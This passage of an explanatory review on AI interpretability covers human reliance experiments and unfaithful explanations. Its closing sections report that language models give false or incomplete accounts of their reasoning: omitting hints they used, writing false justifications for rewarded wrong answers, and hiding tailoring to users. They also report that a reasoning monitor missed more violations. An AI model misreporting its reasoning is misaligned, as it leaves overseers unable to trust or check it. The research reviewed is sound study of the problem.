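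Grote's main example is a network that estimates whether a growth on a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of growths on some of the training images. The network learned typical examples of each kind of edge, and training penalised it for using irrelevant parts of the picture. For a new mammogram, it bases its estimate on how closely a region resembles those examples. It highlights that region, so a radiologist can look at the same edge and disagree.

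The radiologists in the study had an AUC of 0.91, and the network's was about 0.07 lower. Grote describes this as coming close, but the gap is several times the one between additive and opaque models on tabular data. It also doesn't show how much accuracy was lost to interpretability, because the network was compared with people and, as Grote points out, it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done. Another design, BagNet, gives a better indication of that loss. It uses a simple linear rule to combine evidence from small patches of a picture, so a person can see what each patch contributed, and it came close to the best networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

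Grote also asks whether built-in and post-hoc explanations differ as sharply as Rudin suggests. A map of important regions can come from a network's last layers or from a separate program applied to the network. It isn't obvious that the first kind must be more faithful, and both kinds leave most of the network unexplained.

Grote treats the trade-off as an empirical question that a new kind of model could reopen. If the trade-off is real, Grote would prefer a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily across hospitals to one that performs very well in some conditions and very badly in others. Most doctors would probably agree, but the comparison assumes that the interpretable model is the steadier one, and someone still has to show this. Grote also lists better control over the model and fewer diagnostic errors among the benefits that still need testing.

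For text and speech, using only intelligible models is not a serious option. Nobody has built a rule list or an additive model that can do what a large language model does, so anyone who wants those abilities has to accept a system that people understand only in part.

### What people choose when they can't have both

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain who were not AI experts. In the first three, people rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable, even if it performed accurately, across a wide range of uses. The averages in the two nationally representative samples were 3.70 and 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first study, which covered 20 uses, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising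 pictures.

The fourth study varied the details of five uses, such as allocating vaccines or hiring. People wanted explanations more when the stakes were high and when resources were scarce. In the fifth study, participants rated models with accuracies from 60% to 90%, and their interest in explanations hardly fell as accuracy rose.

In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made participants want explanations most.

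However, the preference for accuracy was only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers were spread) in both studies, so many people probably preferred explainability. In the larger study, with 1,344 people, the researchers describe the effects of stakes and scarcity as extremely small. They also acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have biased people towards it. A bigger problem is that one end of the slider was an AI that is not at all accurate, which would be useless however well anyone could explain it. Choosing between such extremes is very different from choosing between models with AUCs of 0.917 and 0.900.

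*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry. The juries spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, jurors chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but gave full explanations, system B was as accurate as an expert and gave partial explanations, and system C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanations.

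| Use | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about lives saved and organs wasted. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you won. Jurors cared less about accuracy in hiring because they doubted that a job has a single best candidate, and they thought a rejected applicant could use the reasons for the decision to improve. In criminal justice, some doubted that an AI could judge anything as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. Jurors also wanted people to be able to challenge decisions based on biased data.

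The choice of witnesses may explain some of the contrast. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other cases, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. The juries also disagreed about hiring. The Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose B.

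Answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the physicians were not asked to give up any accuracy for it.

### What these preferences can justify

The juries' findings give lawmakers a reason to avoid a single rule for every use of AI. Van der Veer and colleagues argue that a universal right to an explanation could go against what citizens want when it would make medical decisions less accurate. The findings informed British guidance that asks organisations to consider the context when they explain AI decisions.

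A vote can't establish that the trade-off exists, though. The researchers assigned the three systems accuracy levels that made the choice clear, and they note that simple models are sometimes just as accurate. Criminal justice may be such a case, if Rudin is right about COMPAS. The eight jurors who chose system C for criminal justice were willing to give up explanations for extra accuracy that a real court might not get. Public opinion supports using an opaque model only if that model has been shown to be more accurate than the best readable one on the people it will be used for.

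A majority also cannot waive an explanation owed to someone else. A patient who chooses the machine surgeon takes on the risk, but a court or bank that chooses an opaque model imposes it on defendants or applicants. Even in the kidney case, where 33 of 36 jurors chose the unexplained system, 13 thought it at least fairly important for the individual to get an explanation. The lottery comparison works for the patient who gets the kidney, but much less well for one who is passed over.

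People answering a survey may also miss problems that build up slowly. Nussberger and colleagues use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for the habit of taking answers now and leaving explanations for later. A drug that works for unknown reasons can be dangerous in combination with another, and they suggest the same could happen if a hospital used one opaque system to diagnose patients and another to decide who gets scarce treatment. Their participants judged one system at a time, and were most willing to accept unexplained answers where a failure would do the most damage.

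## How seeing inside a model changes people's decisions

Surveys and citizens' juries can record how much people want explanations, but not whether explanations improve their decisions. To test that, researchers have to give everyone the same predictions, show only some people how the model reaches them, and compare the groups' decisions.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments, with 3,800 people in the United States, on how seeing inside a model changes people's decisions. The researchers preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

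### Pricing apartments with and without the formula

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. For some participants the model used all eight facts, and for others it used only two. About half of each group saw the model's formula, while the rest saw only its predicted price. The two-feature formula was:

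price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature formula kept these three numbers and added six more. With one exception, the researchers picked apartments for which both formulas gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in people's decisions therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. All of them practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time, and then priced twelve more without feedback. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

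The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, and participants saw this rounded to $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the predicted price would have been $816,000. The model added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that someone in a one-bedroom apartment would hardly use, because it did not include the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

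### Measuring how people use a prediction

Simulation error is the gap between what the model predicts and what a participant thought it would predict. A participant who thought the model would predict $1.1 million for the three-bathroom apartment has a simulation error of $400,000.

Deviation is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's final estimate. If the same person settles on $1.2 million, the deviation is $300,000. A small deviation was sensible on ordinary apartments, since the model was more accurate than the participants, but a large deviation was better on this apartment.

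Deviation can't show whether the model changed anyone's mind. In the third experiment the researchers therefore asked for estimates before and after people saw the prediction, and calculated the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

Here u1 is the person's first estimate, u2 is their final estimate and m is the model's prediction. A weight of 1 means the person adopted the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $0.9 million to $1.2 million when the model predicts $1.5 million has gone halfway, so the weight is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Someone who starts at $1.2 million and stays there has a weight of 0. Both end with a deviation of $300,000, although only the first person moved toward the model's prediction.

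### Easier to predict but harder to correct

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, as the researchers had expected, but those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than even people who saw no formula. The eight-feature model was fully transparent, but showing its nine numbers seems to have made it less intelligible.

Being able to predict the model didn't make people follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature formula deviated from the model's predictions about as much as people with the eight-feature black box did, though they rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. Having any model reduced people's errors, but copying its predictions would have reduced them further.

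On the three-bathroom apartment, people with a model gave higher estimates than people without one, and those who could see a formula stayed closest to the inflated prediction. The gap between people with and without a formula was modest, at about $37,000, or 2% of the predicted price, as calculated from the published test statistics. But it was the opposite of what we would expect if seeing the formula helped people catch its mistakes.

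The other odd apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People who had no model came closer to the sale price than people who had one.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all the prices by ten in case the New York prices had confused people. The results were similar, but the gap on the three-bathroom apartment grew to about 4% of the predicted price.

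In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their first estimates for all twelve apartments before hearing about any model. The weight of advice was no higher for the visible two-feature model than for the eight-feature black box. Labelling the black box a "human expert" made no difference either. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the model's estimate for the three-bathroom apartment as well as everyone else did.

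### Pointing out the unusual apartments

The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment, and that pricing each apartment unaided had made them look at it properly. In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model, with or without seeing its formula. They priced the three-bathroom apartment and an even odder one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million. Half of them saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, with a request to take it into account.

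Again, people who could see the formula corrected the model less when they weren't shown the message. Participants who saw the message moved further from the model's price, and seeing the formula no longer made any difference for the larger apartment. A slight gap may have remained for the smaller one, but it could be due to chance.

The message is an easy remedy if someone knows which cases are unusual. The researchers suggest training a second model to flag them. That could help with strange combinations of features, but it would have done little about the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, because pneumonia patients with asthma were not unusual.

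The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, and they designed apartments to exploit it. Transparency did help them anticipate the model's mistakes, but they had time to search for weak points, while participants were pricing one apartment after another with the formula on the screen. A bank could reasonably let its developers and auditors study a model's workings but show them to loan officers only on request, which is close to what the researchers recommend.

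### Explanations and used cars

The apartment experiments tested formulas, but most people who use an opaque model today would instead see a post-hoc explanation, often in words. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations in a preregistered experiment in which 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced.

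A language model gave three verdicts on each car, one from the photographs, one from the technical details and one from both. Every participant saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, and some saw written explanations. The combined verdict was right for 75% of the cars and, by design, was right equally often whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

| What the researchers added | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
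|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts, all cars | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Separate verdicts, where they agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Separate verdicts, where they disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice. People corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the difference could easily be chance. Overall accuracy rose from 62.4% (0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0) to 65.4%, apparently because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Someone who agreed every time would have scored 75%. If the AI had been right for only a quarter of the cars and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been 47.5% without explanations and 46.9% with them.

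The separate verdicts were more harmful. When the two verdicts agreed, people seem to have taken this as confirmation, though it didn't indicate whether the advice was right. Both verdicts came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The drop from 37.5% to 25.0% is large, but it comes from only eight cars on which the verdicts agreed and the advice was wrong, so its exact size is uncertain.

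These results fit an earlier meta-analysis, cited by Mishra and colleagues, which found that AI assistance improves people's performance and that adding explanations doesn't improve it further on average.

### Ranges instead of single examples

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for counterfactual explanations, which describe how the facts would have to differ for the prediction to change. An ordinary counterfactual gives one alternative, for instance that the model would have predicted a price above a certain level if the house were 20 square metres larger. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 15 to 30 square metres larger.

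In one study, 236 people estimated house prices while seeing an AI's prediction. The prediction came with either no explanation, feature importance scores, single counterfactuals or intervals. The interval group's estimates were closer to the true prices than those of the group with no explanation. When participants later chose between letting the AI set a price and doing it themselves, the interval group also chose the AI more often. That was usually the better choice, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house, because then every group relied on the AI.

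The three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from each other, though Röber and colleagues call intervals superior. They also treat better price estimates as a sign that people understood the model. In a more direct test, participants guessed what the AI would predict for new houses, and no explanation improved their guesses. The interval group may have estimated prices better simply because they stayed closer to a good prediction.

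### Introducing an AI that assesses skin lesions

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied whether a better introduction helps people judge an AI and its explanations. In a preregistered experiment, 418 people in the United Kingdom each looked at an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a heat map. Everyone saw the same display, so the study compares ways of introducing explanations and can't show whether the explanations themselves help.

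One group saw no examples beforehand. Three other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's answer a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference to people's trust. Compared with showing no examples, the warning about altered pictures had some effect on ratings of individual predictions, but the effect depended on the measure. On average, people rated their trust at 70 out of 100 and the AI's accuracy at 72. Their ratings didn't get any closer to its actual performance over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, because nobody told them which predictions were right.

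The researchers conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Differences between batches of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust matched the AI's performance, and the introductions added about 3%. Part of that 31% comes from how the match was measured. The AI was more accurate on some batches than others, so even people who gave every batch the same trust rating would have matched its performance better on some batches than on others. Batches accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. The study measured trust rather than reliance, so nobody had to act on a prediction.

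### Why seeing more can make people less careful

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information. The poor results with the eight-feature formula and the success of the red message support this. But the harm also appeared with the two-feature formula, which has only three numbers, so the formula may have distracted people rather than overloaded them. Someone multiplying the number of bathrooms by $350,000 may not notice that three bathrooms is unusual for a one-bedroom apartment.

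Another possible cause is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those with the two-feature formula could work out that it would predict about $1.5 million. Those with a black box guessed lower because they wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, and seeing that lower number may have lowered their final estimate. In the third experiment, participants saw their own first estimate instead, and the harm disappeared. The fourth experiment had no guessing step, but the harm came back without the message, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole cause.

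People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which placebo explanations, with no useful content, raised people's trust. In their own study, participants responded similarly to agreement, a reassuring sign that gave no information about the car.

The right remedy depends on which of these is at work. Hiding the formula or flagging odd cases should reduce distraction, and asking people to commit to an answer first should reduce anchoring. Neither would necessarily stop someone from being impressed by an explanation they haven't read. Making people think first also has a drawback. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study that used measures such as making people wait before they saw the AI's explanation.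 People followed the AI's advice less often, whether it was wrong or right. They also did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. They therefore don't see over-reliance, meaning following an AI when it is wrong, as an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. They also argue that explanations in earlier studies often took as much effort to check as doing the task.

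Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and each mistake sets a person back the equivalent of ten minutes. Catching every mistake would save 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes per answer on average, so checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than that. If a hard problem takes four minutes to solve alone and one minute to check with an explanation, a sensible person will check it only when there is an explanation. If an easy problem takes 20 seconds either way, they will check it with or without an explanation.

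Five studies with 731 people tested the idea using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time recommended one. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, people followed wrong advice about equally often whether or not they saw the route. On the largest, a 50 by 50 grid, they followed it less often when they saw the route. Later studies found a bigger reduction when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted line rather than a written list of turns. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them more money.

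This is good evidence that explanations can help, but a route through a maze is an unusual explanation because it contains everything needed to check the answer. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer had a visible fault. The apartment formula can't be checked in this way. A participant can confirm that the arithmetic comes to $1,516,000 and still not know what the apartment is worth. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites an argument by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either would alone, because they don't let people verify the answer. The maze result is consistent with this argument, since the route did let people verify the answer.

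In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. They could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict with a click. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

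People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the explanations made no significant difference to either figure. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Putting the evidence on the same page probably led more people to check it by making it easier to do so.

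People read less when they had an explanation. Among those without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Reading less did no measurable harm here, but it could if an explanation left out something important. Every group had the documents, so the study can't show how much having them improved people's judgement. But it suggests that explanations needn't cause over-reliance when people can easily check the evidence themselves.

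In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against a document. Those who also had an explanation from a language model trusted and relied on the AI more than those with the document alone. Their reliance also rose when answers combined information from different places, and the researchers suggest that people may have accepted the easy answer to avoid checking. In a large preregistered experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

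An explanation is most likely to help when it directs people to something they can check in the case itself. A heat map might do this by leading a radiologist to a visible spiky edge, but a doctor who is told that age contributed 0.35 to the log-odds has nothing to look for in the patient.

### From volunteers to professionals

Most of these participants were members of the public doing short tasks for small payments. In the first apartment experiment, they earned $2.50 however well they did. Higher rewards reduced over-reliance in the maze studies, so doctors with a patient's life at stake might check a model's advice more carefully. Doctors also know what an unusual case looks like, and in the used-car study, people who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice.

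Expertise doesn't always stop people from trusting a model too much. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which experts on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, could overtrust wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. Professionals may also have less time than volunteers to check answers, and a doctor who has seen a tool give a thousand good answers has more reason to stop checking.

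Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced quiz players work with AI teammates in 24 competitive games. In one part of each game, the human team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. They gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where that could have happened, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%.

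These players did far better than the apartment volunteers at telling good advice from bad. They knew the subject, committed to an answer first, cared about winning and played repeatedly with the same group of AI systems, and any of these could be the reason. Agreement from an AI system misled them too. When one of the systems backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the correct one 64.5% of the time.

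Explanations seem to have played a small part. When teams revised an answer, they gave the explanation as their reason in 4.4% of cases and agreement between the AI systems in 55%. Teams switched away from wrong answers 12% more often when the explanations cited particular clues in the question. This is only a correlation, and an AI may write better explanations for easier questions.

The apartment experiments are strong evidence that seeing a model's formula does not ensure that people catch its errors. They are much weaker evidence that showing a formula to a radiologist would do harm. A clinical trial could settle that by giving all the doctors the same predictions, showing explanations to a random half and following what happened to the patients. The Swedish mammography trial did not isolate the effect of explanations, because its comparison group had no AI. A suitable trial would also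 need to be large. If an AI is wrong about 5% of patients and explanations raise the share of those errors that doctors catch from 40% to 50%, the explanations change the decision for only one patient in 200.

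## Explanations that sound right but misreport the model

A trial of that kind would show whether explanations help doctors, but not whether the explanations are faithful, that is, whether they correctly report what the model's predictions depended on. Readers can rarely tell whether an explanation is faithful, because they would already need to know how the model works. They can judge only whether it sounds sensible, and an unfaithful explanation can sound sensible too.

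### Fitting a line to a curve

Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by approximating the model near one case with a simpler function. LIME uses a linear model and treats its slopes as the reasons for the prediction.

Suppose an opaque model adds 0.2 × (t − 37)² to the log-odds of death for a patient whose temperature is t degrees Celsius. The curve is U-shaped. A normal temperature of 37°C adds nothing, while 35°C and 39°C both add 0.8. A program without access to this formula runs the model at temperatures slightly above and below the patient's own and fits a straight line to the results. The slope of that line is 0.4 × (t − 37), so it varies with the patient's temperature.

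| Patient's temperature | What the model adds | Slope per degree | The "reason" a doctor would read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39°C | 0.8 | +0.8 | A higher temperature raises the risk |
| 37°C | 0 | 0 | Temperature makes no difference |
| 35°C | 0.8 | −0.8 | A higher temperature lowers the risk |

Each line correctly describes what the model would do if that patient's temperature changed slightly, but it misleads a doctor who takes it as the model's general rule. Extending the line from 39°C down to 35°C gives 0.8 − 4 × 0.8 = −2.4, which would divide the odds of death by about 11, whereas the model more than doubles them at that temperature.

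The explanation for the patient at 37°C can mislead even about that patient. The model gives a low risk partly because the temperature is normal, but the slope at that temperature is zero, so the explanation leaves temperature out. A slope measures the effect of a small change, which is often not what the doctor wants to know.

In a logistic regression, the slope on the log-odds is the same for every patient, so a slope measured for one patient holds for the others. In a network with thousands of inputs, the slope can change in many directions at once, so an explanation of one prediction may not hold even for a very similar input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that changing a single pixel of an image may produce a very different heat map.

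### The same answers for different reasons

Developers often check an explanation by its fidelity. When a small readable model is used to explain an opaque one, fidelity is roughly the share of cases in which the two make the same prediction. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still hide which inputs the opaque model uses.

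The proof relies on two features that always occur together. Suppose that in a lender's records everyone from one neighbourhood belongs to a particular ethnic group, and nobody from elsewhere does. If a model refuses everyone in the group, an explanation that mentions only the neighbourhood will match the model's decision for every applicant in the records. The explanation would be wrong about a member of the group who applied from outside the neighbourhood, but the records contain no such case.

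Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether this kind of explanation would mislead people. They asked 41 American law students, who all reported at least some familiarity with bail decisions, whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it for deciding which defendants to release. The model used race and gender, which the students had earlier picked out as the features it most clearly shouldn't use. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, each of which matched the model's predictions in 97% to 99% of test cases.

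| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with the criminal history but not race or gender | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages mean little, and law students may be easier to mislead than judges. But the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The researchers had warned every participant that the explanations showed only correlations. The model was the same in every group, so its trustworthiness can't explain the differences in trust, which makes the extra trust unwarranted under the definition Jacovi and colleagues use.

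The students' written comments suggest that most of them looked for race and gender, a reasonable check that would have worked on the real rules. Six other students could ask for further explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish that asking questions protects anyone, but these students did have a way to find the problem.

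### Explanations chosen because people like them

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a bank tries several explanation methods and keeps the one its customers find most convincing. If the model relies on something strange, a faithful explanation will reveal it, and customers may rate it lower than one from a method that always gives a familiar reason, such as income. The bank can't tell from these ratings which method was right.

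Lipton warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands may, deliberately or not, make them plausible but misleading. He compares such explanations to the reasons people give in hiring and college admissions, where "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination. A rejected applicant can hardly prove that they had enough leadership, or that a lack of leadership wasn't the reason.

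Lipton also describes a system in which one model chose moves in a game and a second model explained its strategy. Researchers trained the second model to imitate what human players had said about their own play, so it could learn to give good human explanations for moves that the first model had chosen in some other way.

### Language models that state their reasons

When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation seems to come from a better-informed source. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the total was in the nineties, while another worked out that its last digit was 5, which together give 95.

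When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but it isn't the method the model used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. This text is a better candidate for a faithful explanation, because the answer can depend on what the model has already written. Anthropic found one case where the written reasoning matched the model's computation. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that it computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the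 researchers could find no trace of. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to it. However, the tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, so the missing calculation may have taken place undetected.

To measure how often written reasoning leaves something out, researchers add a hint to a question. If the model's answer changes to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic study from April 2025 that did this with two reasoning models. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the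 models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

### What the 2026 tests found

The newer figures are mostly higher, but much of the difference comes from differences between the tests. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints towards a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were only weakly related to model size.

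DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its score in Anthropic's study. Young doesn't present this as an improvement in the model, since the new hints were more explicit, the judge counted more things as an acknowledgment, and the company serving the model might have updated it. Judging the same 10,276 cases with a second scoring method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Comparisons within the study are more informative because they use the same hints and the same judge. DeepSeek's newer model scored 89.9%, compared with 74.8% for R1, and a newer Qwen model scored 68.3%, compared with 56.3% for an older one. These two pairs are weak evidence that newer models score higher.

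The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints they had followed when the hint came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when the hint was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Monitoring the reasoning would therefore catch a larger share of cheating than of cases where a model sticks to its previous answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers, so people who see only the answer are even less likely to learn about the hint. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, but an answer may also omit the hint just because it is short.

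Language models increasingly work as agents that look things up in a user's emails and files, and their explanations are less faithful in that setting. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also gave each model information about the user's leanings. When a model's answer followed those leanings, they checked whether its reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

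All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when a summary stated the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help.

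A model's written reasoning can omit a hint without being false. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. A hint towards answer C might lead a model to examine C first, find a real argument for it and answer on that basis. The explanation would be incomplete, but the argument in it would still have produced the answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The 2025 figures are therefore better evidence of how much models leave out than of how much reasoning they invent.

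Incomplete reasoning can help a person or a second model check for misconduct, but it can also lead the checker to dismiss a correct suspicion. Exame describes a simulation by the British government's AI safety institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. It missed 19% of them when it saw only a record of the other model's actions, and 51% when it could also read that model's full reasoning. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of cases or explain the difference, and other researchers have found situations where reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

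### Whether an approximation is worth having

Rudin, who would rather people used simple models, argues that every post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that such an explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. If an explanation disagrees with the model about two cases in 100, the user usually can't tell which two. Critics call the understanding people get from such explanations "ersatz".

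The argument works well against a small model that stands in for the whole of a large one. It is much weaker against an explanation of one decision, which can be incomplete without being false. If a lender's model refused an applicant but would have accepted them with another €500 in their account, an explanation that says so is true, even though it leaves out most of the model.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that even an approximation can be useful. It cites an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how changes to a model's inputs would change its outputs. A doctor who can make such predictions knows something about the model, even if the explanation simplifies how it works. It also cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions on chest X-rays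 when heat maps accompanied the AI's predictions. The radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

Hatherley and colleagues add that medicine already depends on experts' explanations of their own judgements, even though these often don't match the mental processes behind them. Like explanations of AI models, they can also be biased and make people overconfident, so critics seem to hold AI to a higher standard than human experts.

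The X-ray result is the strongest part of this reply because it measures doctors' accuracy. But it is one study, and in other experiments explanations have not improved people's performance on average. The result also doesn't show that the heat maps were faithful. A map can help a radiologist by pointing out a suspicious spot to examine, even if the network used something else. The comparison with human experts is less persuasive. Lipton's admissions officers are human experts too, and people's misleading reasons are a poor reason to build machines that also mislead.

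How much faithfulness matters depends on what someone will do with the explanation. A radiologist who checks every highlighted spot needs the highlights to point to places worth checking. But if a bank tells a rejected borrower that a debt was the reason, and the borrower spends a year paying it off, that debt needs to have actually caused the rejection.

### Testing an explanation

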